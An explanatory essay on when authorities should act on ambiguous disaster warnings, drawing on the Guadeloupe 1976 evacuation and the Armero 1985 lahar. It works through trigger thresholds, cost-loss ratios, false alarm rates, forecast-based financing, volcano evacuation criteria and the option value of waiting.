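# Committing to a catastrophe response while the warning is still ambiguous

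## The choice between acting early and waiting

Many catastrophes give warning, but the warning is often unclear. Earthquakes under a volcano may lead to an eruption or die away. A newly found asteroid may be on course for Earth or may miss it by a wide margin. Waiting would settle the question, but some protective responses have to start early. A large town takes hours or days to empty, and a spacecraft may take years to reach an asteroid. Governments then have to choose between acting on a warning that may come to nothing and waiting for better evidence, which may leave too little time to respond. Decision theorists, hazard scientists and lawyers have developed tools for this choice, such as thresholds fixed in advance, methods for valuing delay, and precautionary rules.

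### Guadeloupe 1976 and Nevado del Ruiz 1985

La Soufrière is a volcano on Guadeloupe, a French island in the Caribbean. Instruments there normally recorded about 15 earthquakes a month. The number began to climb in July 1975 and passed 600 in March 1976. On 8 July 1976 the volcano exploded, throwing out steam and old rock. The prefect, who represented the French state on the island, needed to know whether fresh magma was rising underneath. If it was, a violent eruption could follow with little further warning, as happened at Montagne Pelée on Martinique in 1902.

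*Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) sets out what the scientists told the prefect and when. In July Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of the Paris institute in charge, played down the danger. On 10 August John Tomblin, a specialist from Trinidad, put the chance that magma was present at 0.25 and the chance that any magma present would lead to a large eruption at 0.5, a combined chance of one in eight. Within days another scientist reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, a sign of new magma. On the morning of 15 August the prefect ordered everyone out of the danger area, and by nine that evening about 73,600 people had left, nearly half of them in the preceding three days. On 16 August he put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

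The feared eruption never came. La Soufrière had 26 explosions by March 1977, but none brought up new magma, and nobody died. The volcanic glass thought to be fresh turned out to be debris from an eruption of about 1530. Evacuees stayed away for four to six months, according to Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*. Hincks and colleagues cite an estimated cost of about 342 million US dollars at 1976 rates, or some 60% of Guadeloupe's annual GDP.

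The worst danger at Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano in the Colombian Andes, is the lahar, a fast flow of mud and debris that forms when an eruption melts the ice. In 1845 a lahar ran over the site where the town of Armero later stood. Earthquakes and gas plumes began at Ruiz in late 1984. Tomblin, by then with the United Nations' disaster relief office, inspected the volcano in March 1985 and recommended seismographs, a risk map and an emergency plan.

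The fullest account of what officials knew is the National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991). Its chapter *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness* records that in August 1985 Colombia's geological institute noted that, worldwide, earthquakes like those at Ruiz had accompanied large eruptions about 25% of the time. In October the institute finished a map that showed mud covering all of Armero, and it put the chance of catastrophic mudflows at 100% if Ruiz erupted. The Colombian Congress complained that such warnings might scare the public. Armero's people were still at home on the night of 13 November, when a fairly small eruption melted part of the ice. Mud reached them at about 11 p.m., along the path shown on the map. The report's *Executive Summary* gives estimates of 20,000 to 24,000 deaths in the town.

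Voight (1990), in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, traces the delay partly to the government's unwillingness to accept the financial and political consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm. The science was too imprecise for a reliable last-minute warning, so waiting was a calculated risk, and the deaths followed from it. *The Warning Period*, the American team's chapter on the final hours, leaves more room for misunderstanding. Armero's mayor reportedly pictured the mud as slow-moving and thought there would be plenty of time to act once it came. Both accounts can be true, since the national government and the town hall made different mistakes. On Voight's account, only the government was weighing the risk of acting too early against the risk of waiting too long.

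Going by the figures available beforehand, Ruiz looked more dangerous than the volcano in Guadeloupe. Tomblin's estimate for Guadeloupe was one in eight. The base rate for Ruiz was one in four, and a large eruption there was almost certain to destroy Armero. The comparison is rough, because the Ruiz figure is a worldwide count with no stated time limit, while Tomblin's is his own judgement of a single volcano. Even so, the authorities ordered an evacuation in Guadeloupe and not in Armero.

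Sorting cases by what the authorities did and by what the hazard did gives four outcomes:

| | The catastrophe comes, or would have come | The catastrophe would not have come anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Response in time | Hit (Pinatubo 1991) | False alarm (Guadeloupe 1976) |
| No response, or one too late to work | Miss (Armero 1985) | Correct inaction (La Soufrière's earlier earthquake swarms) |

A false alarm is a response to a warning of a catastrophe that would not have happened even without the response. The American swine flu vaccinations of 1976 are another well-known case. A miss is a catastrophe for which there is no response, or one that starts too late to work. Armero counts as a miss even though officials were sending radio messages about it all evening. Guadeloupe is a slightly imperfect example of a false alarm, since ash and acid gas fouled springs and pasture near the volcano,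 giving the closest villages some reason to leave anyway.

The hit in the table is Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines. *Communication when it is needed most* describes how volcanologists forecast its 1991 eruption, one of the largest of the century, and how a film about volcanic hazards persuaded sceptical residents to leave. Correct inaction gets far less attention, though it may be the most common of the four outcomes. Hincks and colleagues count six bursts of earthquakes at La Soufrière between 1956 and 1975 that may have been caused by magma pushing upwards, the last of which began the 1975–77 crisis. None led to an eruption of magma. A government that evacuated the area each time would have done so about once every three years.

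After some responses, it is harder to tell whether the catastrophe would have happened. An evacuation does not stop a volcano, so everyone can see afterwards whether it erupted. But if a spacecraft pushes an asteroid off course, nobody can observe whether it would have hit, so the only way to judge whether the mission was necessary is to calculate where the asteroid would have gone.

### Triggers and decision deadlines

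A trigger is a condition, often a probability threshold, that planners set in advance and that starts a stated action when it is met. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016) examine the UK Met Office's tool of this kind for severe weather in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*. The tool sorts the likelihood of bad weather into bands, with boundaries at 20, 40 and 60%, and combines the band with the expected impact to pick a warning colour. A low likelihood of high-impact weather gives an amber warning, one level above the yellow given for a high likelihood of low-impact weather. Economou and colleagues object that the colours aren't based on an explicit figure for the cost of a false alarm, so nobody can tell whether the thresholds are in the right place. The cost-loss rule, which compares the cost of responding with the loss that the response would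 prevent, supplies that figure.

Neither Guadeloupe nor Armero seems to have had a trigger in this sense. Guadeloupe had a contingency plan with phases, but the order of 15 August followed an urgent request from three scientists, and no agreed probability appears in the chronology. Armero had a map and the beginnings of a plan. In hindsight, a rule that everyone in the mapped zone walks uphill as soon as ash falls would have saved the town, because ash began to fall there at four or five in the afternoon, at least six hours before the mud arrived. The same rule would also have emptied Chinchiná, on the other side of the mountain, on 11 September, when a smaller eruption dusted it with ash and hurt nobody. Whether such false alarms are acceptable depends on how often they happen and on whether people would still walk uphill the third or fourth time.

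The decision deadline is the last time at which a given response can start and still work. If the catastrophe strikes at time *T* and the response takes *L* to carry out, the deadline is *T* − *L*. Because *L* differs between responses, so does the deadline. Many people in Armero could have walked to high ground in under half an hour, so the deadline for a resident who was awake and knew the way was about 10:30 p.m. Officials needed longer because they had to wake a whole town during a thunderstorm while the power was failing. The National Research Council team estimates that officials had up to an hour and three-quarters to sound a general alert. In Guadeloupe, clearing the last 40,000 people took about twelve hours, with the roads under control and a plan already in place.

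For a volcano, *T* is unknown, so the deadline is uncertain too. The working assumption in Guadeloupe was that any violent explosion would come at or near the start of an eruption, so the prefect could not count on a clearer signal twelve hours ahead. As far as he could tell, the deadline might have been that same morning.

Knowledge of a threat therefore improves with time, while the list of workable responses shrinks. In March 1985 Tomblin could say only that the signs at Ruiz might point to an eruption, but every response was still open, including drills and an orderly evacuation by daylight. By October the geologists knew where the mud would go. On 12 November a party climbed to the summit and still saw no clear sign of an imminent explosion. The uncertainty ended at about 9:45 p.m. the next day, when civil defence officials in Murillo, a town nearer the crater, radioed that Ruiz had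 erupted. The regional director then tried to order Armero to evacuate but could not make contact. The only response left was for people to run for the hills in the dark, and most of them did not know that they should.

Scientists can also run short of time for analysis. *Scientific response to the 2024–2025 dyke intrusions in the Fentale-Dofen Region, Ethiopia* describes a committee that met on 2 January 2025, while magma was moving underground, to advise on which places faced the greatest danger. There was no time for the fieldwork that a formal hazard map required, so the committee drew a much simpler map. It marked a strip extending four kilometres either side of the likely fissure. The members knew that lava could travel further, but they limited the strip because a wider zone would have made an evacuation more expensive.

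Knowledge improves on average over time, but it can get worse from one week to the next. In Guadeloupe, the mistaken report of fresh glass made the evidence worse in mid-August. A laboratory at Los Alamos reported on 19 September that ash from the first explosion contained no fresh glass, but the argument continued into October. If the prefect had waited for that one point to be settled, he would have waited at least five weeks without knowing whether the volcano was about to explode.

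Hurricanes are frequent enough for researchers to measure the trade-off. Regnier (2008), in *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, built a model of storm movement from the tracks of past Atlantic hurricanes and combined it with the time that cities typically need to evacuate. Officials who want no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must accept that at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and in some places over 90%. Suppose that ten hurricanes hit a city and its officials evacuate in time for nine. If 76% of evacuations are false alarms, they will have ordered about 37, including about 28 for storms that went elsewhere. At 90%, they will have ordered 90, including 81 false alarms.

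Better forecasts would lower those numbers, and so would a faster response, for example through extra buses or wider roads. A city that can evacuate in 48 hours instead of 72 can decide later, using a better forecast. Regnier estimates that this reduction would save hundreds of millions of dollars a year on average across major population centres. In a later paper, *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, Regnier (2020) finds that for some regions with lead times of 48 to 72 hours, each six-hour reduction in lead time can cut the false alarm rate by more than 10%.

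### Two kinds of ambiguity

The choice between acting early and waiting is easier when there is a probability to work with and further observation will refine it. Astronomers who have just found an asteroid know its orbit only roughly, so they calculate the range of paths that fit their observations. The impact probability is the share of those paths that meet Earth, with each path weighted by how well it fits. New observations narrow the range, and the probability eventually moves towards zero or one. Astronomers can often predict when the next useful observation will come, so they know roughly what they would gain by waiting. Hurricane forecasters can do much the same for storm tracks, using a long record of past storms instead of orbital mechanics.

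In other cases experts cannot agree on a probability, and more data may not resolve the disagreement. A new virus or technology has no long record, and specialists can differ over which past cases resemble it. The prefect of Guadeloupe was in nearly this position. Within about five weeks, Tazieff called the probability of a deadly flow of hot gas and ash extremely low, Tomblin put the probability of a large eruption at one in eight, and the prefect himself treated disaster as almost certain.

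After thirty years of further research, the warning signs of 1976 were still hard to interpret. In 2007 Hincks and colleagues asked seven volcanologists, including some of the study's own authors, to judge what the observations implied. Their paper, *A Bayesian Belief Network for a retrospective analysis*, describes the signs as generally weak evidence of the volcano's internal state. The group's combined range for how often magma stirs beneath La Soufrière ran from about once in 3,300 years to three times a year. The exercise put the chance of a magmatic eruption within three months of 31 August 1976 at about 0.4 and the chance of no eruption at 0.5. But the inputs included the mistaken glass report, and Hincks and colleagues concede that some of their estimates may be too high, so the 0.4 is better read as a summary of divided opinion than as a measurement.

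A rule to evacuate at a set probability achieves much more when every observatory can calculate the same figure. Suppose Guadeloupe had adopted a rule to evacuate at 20%. Everyone would have stayed at home under Tomblin's estimate of one in eight (12.5%), but left under the 2007 group's median of about 30% for the weeks after the July explosion. The rule would have shifted the argument from whether to evacuate to whose estimate to use, which is some progress.

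The evacuation of Guadeloupe was probably a good decision with a bad outcome. Hincks and colleagues judge it rational and defensible on the evidence available at the time. An international committee of scientists endorsed it in November 1976, when about 7,000 people were still living in relocation centres.

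## Setting a trigger from the costs of false alarms and misses

Whether a one-in-eight chance of a large eruption justified evacuating the slopes of La Soufrière depends on the cost of the evacuation and the loss it would have prevented if that eruption had happened. The cost-loss rule, which meteorologists have studied since the 1960s, uses these two figures to set a trigger.

### Deriving the rule

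Responding costs *C*, and without a response the catastrophe, which has probability *p*, would cause a loss *L* (which no longer stands for lead time). We assume for now that the response prevents the whole loss. A government that responds pays *C* whether or not the catastrophe comes, while one that does nothing loses *pL* on average. Responding is therefore cheaper on average when *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*, so the trigger is the cost-loss ratio *C*/*L*. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the rule in this form for users of weather forecasts.

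Suppose that evacuating a town costs £2 million and would prevent a loss of £20 million if the catastrophe happened. The trigger is then a probability of 2/20, or 10%. At 15%, the expected loss from doing nothing is £3 million, which is more than the evacuation costs, so the town should evacuate. At 5%, the expected loss is only £1 million, so people should stay at home.

The rule also implies a tolerable number of false alarms. Ten evacuations ordered at a probability of exactly 10% cost £20 million and on average prevent one loss of £20 million, so the town breaks even with nine false alarms for every hit. Regnier finds that at least 76% of hurricane evacuations must be false alarms. At a 76% false alarm rate, evacuations still save money on average if each costs less than 24% of the loss it could prevent.

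Few responses prevent the whole loss. If a response prevents only a fraction *e* of it, a government that responds pays *C* and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, compared with *pL* if it does nothing. The response therefore reduces the expected loss by *peL* and is worthwhile when *p* > *C*/(*eL*). If the town's evacuation would prevent only half of the £20 million loss, the trigger doubles to 20%. If so many people can no longer leave in time that the evacuation would prevent only a quarter, the trigger is 40%. If it would prevent less than a tenth, the trigger exceeds 100% and no probability can justify the expense. A government that waits for a higher probability may therefore find that the trigger has risen too.

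### Why most warnings of a rare event are false

The rule requires a probability, but many warning systems give only a yes or a no. To turn a yes into a probability, a forecaster needs the base rate, the hit rate and the false alarm rate. The base rate is how often the event happens. The hit rate is the share of events that a warning precedes. The false alarm rate is the share of uneventful occasions on which the system gives a warning.

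Take a detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and run it for 10,000 days:

| Base rate | Events | Hits | False alarms | Share of warnings that come true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 10 | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1 day in 100 | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 10 | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but its warnings become less believable as events become rarer, because the 5% of uneventful days that produce false alarms come to far outnumber the 90% of events it detects. With a trigger of 10%, the town should act on a warning of the one-in-a-hundred event and ignore a warning of the one-in-a-thousand event. To justify acting on the rarer warning, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.8% without losing any hits. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease.

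The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that turn out false. In the bottom row, the rate is 5% and the ratio is 98%. Regnier's 76% figure is a false alarm ratio.

### Average losses and worst losses

Raising a detector's sensitivity usually produces more hits but also more false alarms. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) finds that the best setting depends on whether the user wants to lose less on average or to avoid the worst outcomes.

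The worked example is a month of daily forecasts for a hazard such as a hard frost, which happens on one day in 30. An unprotected frost costs 1 and protection costs 0.1, so the cost-loss ratio is 0.1. The forecasts are moderately good. The average loss over the month is lowest at a false alarm rate of 0.08. Stephenson then looks at the loss that the user exceeds in only one month in a hundred, a measure that banks call value-at-risk, and this is lowest at a false alarm rate of 0.23. Stephenson's formulas also give the following figures for each setting:

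| | Never warn | False alarm rate 0.08 | False alarm rate 0.23 | Always warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0 | 47% | 75% | 100% |
| Warnings a month | 0 | 2.8 | 7.4 | 30 |
| Average loss a month | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 3.00 |
| Chance of three or more missed frosts | 7.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0 |

Judged by average loss, the more sensitive setting is barely better than having no forecasts at all. Its benefit is in the bottom row. The average treats ten false alarms as equal to one missed frost, since both add up to a loss of 1. But false alarms accumulate slowly and predictably, while missed frosts sometimes cluster, and the worst months are those with several misses. A user who moves from 0.08 to 0.23 accepts about 0.18 more loss a month on average to make such months much rarer, much as a householder pays an insurer more than the average claim.

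The gap between the two aims widens as the event gets rarer. For warnings to beat doing nothing on average, they must cost less in total than the losses they prevent, so the number of warnings per event must stay below the hit rate divided by the cost-loss ratio. With a hit rate of 90% and a ratio of 0.1, the limit is nine warnings per event. With a hit rate of 5%, it is one warning for every two events. Stephenson expects very rare weather to resemble the 5% case, because forecasts typically lose their connection with outcomes as events become more extreme. A user who minimises average loss would then issue far fewer warnings than there are events. This conclusion depends heavily on the falling hit rate, so it may not apply to a volcano like Ruiz, which showed signs of unrest for a year before it erupted.

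The case for tolerating more false alarms looks strong for catastrophes, because an average over many months is of little use to a town that can be destroyed only once. But value-at-risk, here the loss exceeded one time in a hundred, is a poor guide to the rarest catastrophes. If the chance of a catastrophe over the whole period is below 1%, value-at-risk is zero even for a government that never responds, so a government that minimised it would ignore the catastrophe. Governments need other methods for tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

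### Weather warnings with more than two levels

A weather service can choose among several warning levels, and Economou and colleagues extend the cost-loss rule to any number of them. For each level, the forecaster multiplies the loss in each kind of weather by the probability of that weather and adds up the results. The forecaster then issues the level with the smallest total. With two levels and two kinds of weather, this reduces to the original rule.

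To try the method, they drew up two illustrative tables of losses on a scale from 0 to 100, one for a typical member of the public and one for the forecaster. The public loses money and effort by taking precautions, and loses more when caught unprepared. The forecaster loses reputation. A red warning followed by almost no rain counts as a loss of 25 for the public and 70 for the forecaster.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of very heavy rain and an 80% chance of hardly any. These are the expected losses at each level:

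| | Green | Yellow | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 20 | 13.6 | 16.4 | 25 |
| Forecaster | 20 | 30 | 42 | 56 |

Given the same probabilities, a yellow warning is best for the public, but the forecaster would do better to issue none.

Economou and colleagues ran both rules on rainfall forecasts for the English county of Devon in the winter of 2013–14. The rule based on the public's losses called for a red warning in the three heaviest forecast categories, while the rule based on the forecaster's losses never called for one. The Met Office tool issued one red warning all winter and behaved more like the forecaster's rule. Economou and colleagues chose the losses themselves, so the comparison cannot establish that the Met Office warned too rarely.

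### A budget for acting in vain

Aid agencies have traditionally raised most of their money after a disaster. The 2011 famine in southern Somalia followed eleven months of warnings, and for several of those months the joint appeal for the country was only 47% funded. Within two months of the famine declaration, donors had given more than the original request. In *Forecast-based financing*, Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015) attribute the delay partly to donors' discomfort with paying to prepare for a disaster that is likely but not certain, and partly to the blame that falls on officials who act when no disaster follows.

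The Red Cross and local disaster managers agree in advance which actions are worth taking at each forecast probability, who will carry them out and what each will cost. When a forecast reaches an agreed probability, a standing fund releases the money without a new appeal.

Coughlan de Perez and colleagues add a cost, Δ*C*, for acting in vain, which can represent the expense of returning supplies to the warehouse or the loss of public trust. If *a* is the number of hits and *b* the number of false alarms, the scheme is worthwhile when *aL* > (*a* + *b*)*C* + *b*Δ*C*. The right-hand side is also the amount the fund needs, so the budget covers false alarms from the start.

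In a British trial of extreme rainfall alerts, flooding followed 9 of 36 advisories in the areas studied. Suppose an aid agency had spent £10,000 responding to each advisory, plus another £2,000 for each false alarm. Its total cost would have been £414,000, including £324,000 for false alarms. The scheme would still have paid for itself if each response to a real flood prevented more than £46,000 of damage.

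British emergency responders wanted far more certainty than that. They indicated that raising awareness was the only feasible action if fewer than 70% of alerts came true. As a cost-loss ratio, 70% would suit a response that costs 70% as much as the damage it prevents. Clearing drains or checking pumps surely costs less, so the responders were probably considering something besides money, such as the embarrassment of a wasted call-out.

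The inequality tests the scheme only as a whole. Responding to forecasts of 80% may save so much that the total stays positive even if the agency loses money by also responding to forecasts of 5%. To find the best threshold, planners also have to check that the weakest forecasts they respond to are worth the cost of responding.

The first pilot funds held €100,000 for Uganda and €50,000 for Togo. National societies can now get up to 500,000 Swiss francs from the Red Cross's emergency fund, according to the Anticipation Hub's page *Forecast-based Action by the DREF*. In early 2024 the fund sent almost that amount to Bangladesh for a heatwave in Dhaka. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre says the money was meant to help 124,000 people. At about four francs per person, such an action is cheap enough that it can justify a low trigger.

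The record of a simplified version, launched in 2022, is mixed. *Pilot phase Review* (2025), by the international Red Cross federation (IFRC), reports five activations by June 2025. The hazard arrived in Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Greece but not in Nepal or Djibouti. In two of the three countries where it arrived, the money came much closer to the event than planned, which lost chances to protect people. Two false alarms in five activations would be an excellent ratio for low-cost precautions, but five cases are too few to judge the triggers. The late releases seem the more serious problem, because a late response prevents less of the loss.

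The German Red Cross argues in *Prevention is better than cure* that over time the benefits of early action will more than make up for occasionally acting in vain. MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd (2021), in *Playing the long game*, estimated how long that might take for seasonal forecasts, which give only one chance to act each year. They simulated a disaster that strikes one year in five and costs $1,000, and a response that costs $200. With a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm ratio of 40%, acting on the forecast costs about $93 a year on average, compared with $200 for never acting, but it takes around 20 years to be 95% sure of having saved money. With weaker but realistic forecasts (a hit rate of 40% and a false alarm ratio of 60%), it takes at least 50 years. A sound trigger can therefore look like a failure for longer than most aid programmes last, and may be abandoned after an early run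 of bad luck.

### Woo's criterion for evacuating a volcano

*Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions* (Woo, 2008) adapts the cost-loss rule to volcanoes. Suppose that *N* people live in the danger zone, evacuation costs *R* per person, and society values each life at *V*. Evacuating everyone costs *NR*. If the volcano erupts, the evacuation saves the lives of a fraction *E* of them, which prevents a loss of *ENV*. *N* cancels out, so the trigger is an eruption probability of (*R*/*V*)/*E*.

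*Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2009) applies this to Vesuvius. It puts the cost of a three-month evacuation at about €8,000 per person, roughly a quarter of Italy's annual GDP per head, and the value of a life at €800,000 or more, so *R*/*V* is about 0.01. Simulations suggest that a fast flow of hot gas and ash would cover 10–20% of the surrounding area, and *E* is about 0.10 after allowing for people who fail to leave in time. Dividing *R*/*V* by *E* gives a trigger of 10%.

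*E* corresponds to *e* in the general rule. If only half as many people got out in time, *E* would drop to 0.05 and the trigger would rise to 20%. For a small area directly in the path of the flow, where everyone who stayed would die, *E* is close to 1 and the trigger falls to 1%. Further out, the probability of danger may never reach the trigger. Only about one in ten eruptions of Vesuvius would be large enough to threaten the outer zone, so even if an eruption were certain, the probability of danger there would be 10%. Evacuating that zone is worthwhile only if more than a tenth of its people would owe their lives to the evacuation, which Marzocchi and Woo think unlikely.

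Both *R* and *V* rise with national income, so the ratio of 0.01 should hold roughly in poorer countries too. The map of Armero showed mud over the whole town, which implies an *E* near 1 and a trigger near 1%. The 25% base rate for Ruiz had no time limit, whereas the trigger is for an eruption during a three-month evacuation. But 25% is so far above 1% that even if it were spread over several years, there would still be a case for evacuating people for at least part of that time.

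Guadeloupe is a much closer call. Evacuees there stayed away for four to six months, which raises *R*/*V* to between 0.013 and 0.02. With the Vesuvius figure of 0.10 for *E*, the trigger is 13–20%. Tomblin's estimate of 12.5% falls just short of that, while the experts' 2007 estimate of 40% is well above it. In August 1976 nobody knew how long the evacuation would last. For a one-month evacuation, the trigger would have been about 3%, well below Tomblin's estimate.

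### Whose costs, and what a life is worth

The derivation assumes that the same person bears both *C* and *L*. In Colombia, however, the government would have borne the political damage from a false alarm, while the people of Armero bore the loss. MacLeod and colleagues point out a similar split in humanitarian aid, where foreign donors pay for the precautions and other people suffer the disaster. A resident may find a 5% chance of a deadly flow intolerable, but Marzocchi and Woo observe that a volcanologist has reason to hold back at that probability, because no scientist wants to be accused of causing a false alarm without full evidence.

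In an evacuation, visitors can go home with little disruption, whereas residents may lose months of income, so the rule gives visitors a lower trigger. Marzocchi and Woo suggest that giving evacuees food rations or a living allowance would lower the trigger for residents as well. That follows only if *C* counts just the evacuees' own costs, because an allowance moves part of the cost to taxpayers without changing the total. An allowance could still lower the trigger by persuading more people to leave, which would raise *E*.

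Woo's criterion also needs a price for a life. The Vesuvius figure comes from the authorities' offer of €30,000 to families who moved away from the volcano for good. For an average family of 3.5, that is about €8,600 each. Marzocchi and Woo estimate that a long-term resident has roughly a 1% chance of dying in an eruption, so the authorities were in effect willing to pay €860,000 per life saved. The inference is shaky because the offer may reflect what the budget allowed or what officials thought families would accept, rather than the value of a life.

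*Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* (Wild, Bebbington and colleagues, 2023) calculates triggers for evacuating any given spot in Auckland, which sits on a field of small volcanoes. It uses two prices for a life: NZ$4.46 million, an estimate of the value of a statistical life, and NZ$1.8 million, which is 25 times GDP per head. For a three-month evacuation, the trigger is 0.8% with the higher price and 2.0% with the lower. For one month, the triggers are 0.3% and 0.7%. The highest trigger is about seven times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from the price put on a life and the length of the evacuation, not from disagreement about the volcano. Choosing a trigger by instinct doesn't avoid pricing lives, because that trigger also implies a price, even if nobody states it.

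On the cost side, Wild and colleagues note that the formula leaves out stress and damage to wellbeing, and that the economic harm may spread well beyond the evacuees when factories lose their staff or supply chains break. This happened in Guadeloupe, where the estimated cost was 60% of annual GDP, although most people elsewhere on the island never had to move. If every person on the island had produced nothing for six months, the loss would have been 50%. A trigger based only on the evacuees' lost output would have been too low.

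A response can also kill people. If it kills a share *h* of those who take part, the cost per person becomes *R* + *hV* and Woo's trigger becomes (*R*/*V* + *h*)/*E*. At Vesuvius, one death per 1,000 evacuees would raise the trigger from 10% to 11%, and one per 100 would raise it to 20%. This complicates Marzocchi and Woo's advice to move frail people early. They reason that the frail are more likely to die in an eruption, so *E* is higher for them and the trigger lower. But if the journey is dangerous for a hospital patient, *h* is higher too, and that patient's trigger may be higher than a healthy neighbour's.

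## When waiting for better evidence is worth its cost

The cost-loss rule compares responding now with never responding. Governments can usually also wait, learn more and then decide. Waiting saves the cost of the response if the threat turns out to be false, but a late response may prevent less of the loss.

### A two-period example

Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% probability and would cause a loss of 1,000, and a response that costs 10 would prevent the whole loss. The probability is higher than the cost-loss ratio of 1%, so responding now is better than doing nothing, which would cost 20 on average.

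The government could also wait for a test that will show for certain whether the threat is real. By then, a response would prevent only a fraction *e* of the loss. If the threat is false, which has a probability of 98%, the government pays nothing. If it is real, the government pays 10 and still loses (1 − *e*) × 1,000. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

0.02 × (10 + (1 − *e*) × 1,000).

If the late response still prevents 90% of the loss, waiting costs 2.2, compared with 10 for acting now. If it prevents only 30%, waiting costs 14.2, so the government should act now. The two choices cost the same when the late response prevents 51% of the loss (*e* = 0.51).

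In general, waiting for a perfect test is better when *e* is greater than 1 − (*C*/*L*)(1 − *p*)/*p*. With a cost-loss ratio of 1%, this gives:

| Probability of the catastrophe | Share of the loss that a late response must prevent |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 2% | 51% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 25% | 97% |

The more likely the threat, the weaker the case for waiting, because waiting saves the government money only if the threat is false. At Armero, proof came about an hour and a quarter before the mud. With the town's cost-loss ratio of about 1% and the base rate of 25%, waiting for that proof made sense only if a last-minute evacuation could save at least 97% as many people as an early one. Even if the chance of an eruption during any one evacuation was only 5%, the threshold would have been 81%.

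Real tests also make mistakes. Suppose the test misses one real threat in ten but never gives a false alarm. The expected cost of waiting rises from 2.2 to 3.98 if *e* is 0.9, and from 14.2 to 14.78 if *e* is 0.3. The break-even value of *e* rises from 0.51 to 0.57. Misses do more harm when *e* is 0.9 because they prevent a late response that would have worked well. After a negative result, the probability of catastrophe is still about 0.2%. That is too low to justify a response, so the government stands down and suffers the whole loss if the catastrophe occurs.

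False alarms matter less here than missed threats, because an unnecessary response carries a loss of 10 and a missed catastrophe a loss of 1,000. If the test also raised the alarm for 5% of false threats, the expected loss from waiting would rise by only 0.49.

### Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, as quasi-option value, in a study of whether to develop wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result for a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forest. Both studies compared taking a permanent step with leaving that step available for later.

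Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the calculation. A planner who leaves the land alone can develop it next year, after learning which use is more valuable. The planner will then get the better of the two uses, whichever it turns out to be. An analyst who replaces each uncertain benefit with its average instead picks the use that looks better today and sticks to it. Option value is the difference between the two results:

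E[max(benefit of developing, benefit of preserving)] − max(E[benefit of developing], E[benefit of preserving]),

where E means the average over everything that the planner might learn. The difference is never negative, since a planner can always ignore new information. Fisher admits to having been among the generations of analysts who left it out.

In the two-period example with *e* at 0.9, a government that waited and learned nothing would do best to respond anyway, at an expected cost of 12 (10 for the response and 2 for the loss it no longer prevents). With the perfect test, the expected cost of waiting is 2.2, so the option value is 9.8. With *e* at 0.3, a government that learned nothing would do best not to respond, at an expected cost of 20. The test reduces this to 14.2, so the option value is 5.8.

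Option value is therefore positive in both cases, but waiting is right in only one. The government also has to count the loss from delay, which is how much worse off it would be if it waited and learned nothing. That loss is 2 in the first case (12 − 10) and 10 in the second (20 − 10). Waiting is worthwhile when the option value exceeds the loss from delay. An official who says that waiting "keeps our options open" has mentioned the option value but not the loss.

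Economists who study business investment use the term slightly differently, to mean the gain from being allowed to postpone a decision. In the example, that gain is 7.8 in the first case and zero in the second, because the government would not delay even if allowed to. Fisher argues that the two concepts are formally equivalent, but their values are equal only when delay would be the better choice even without learning. Hanemann (1989) also distinguishes option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole, in *Information and the concept of option value*.

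### Two irreversibilities that pull against each other

In Arrow and Fisher's example, only development is permanent, but a government facing a catastrophe can make two kinds of permanent mistake. It cannot recover money sunk in an unnecessary response, which is a reason to delay, and it may be unable to undo damage that happens while it waits, which is a reason to hurry.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives a numerical example. A government can pay $2 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year. In ten years, that figure will turn out to be either $10 or $30, with equal probability, and the policy will be worth adopting only if it is $30. The pollutant breaks down at 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%.

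Waiting ten years is $87 million better than acting now. It saves an average of $1.330 billion in policy costs, because the government pays later and only half the time, but adds $1.243 billion of damage. A standard cost-benefit analysis nevertheless favours acting now, since the policy prevents $2.5 billion of damage for $2 billion.

Changing a single assumption can reverse the result. If the pollutant breaks down at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage from delay rises to $1.492 billion and acting now is better by $162 million. Acting now is also better, by $98 million, if the government can recover 90% of its money by cancelling the policy after ten years.

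More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive in this model. If the harm per ton will be either zero or $40, the average is still $20, but the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". With the average held fixed, waiting is valuable only because the harm may turn out to be low, in which case the government avoids paying for a policy it would regret.

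That principle needs care when applied to catastrophes. Evidence that the worst case is worse than previously thought will normally raise the estimated average loss too, which strengthens the case for acting. Pindyck's policy also has no decision deadline. It still prevents all later emissions if it is adopted in year ten, whereas an evacuation must start before the mud arrives to save anyone.

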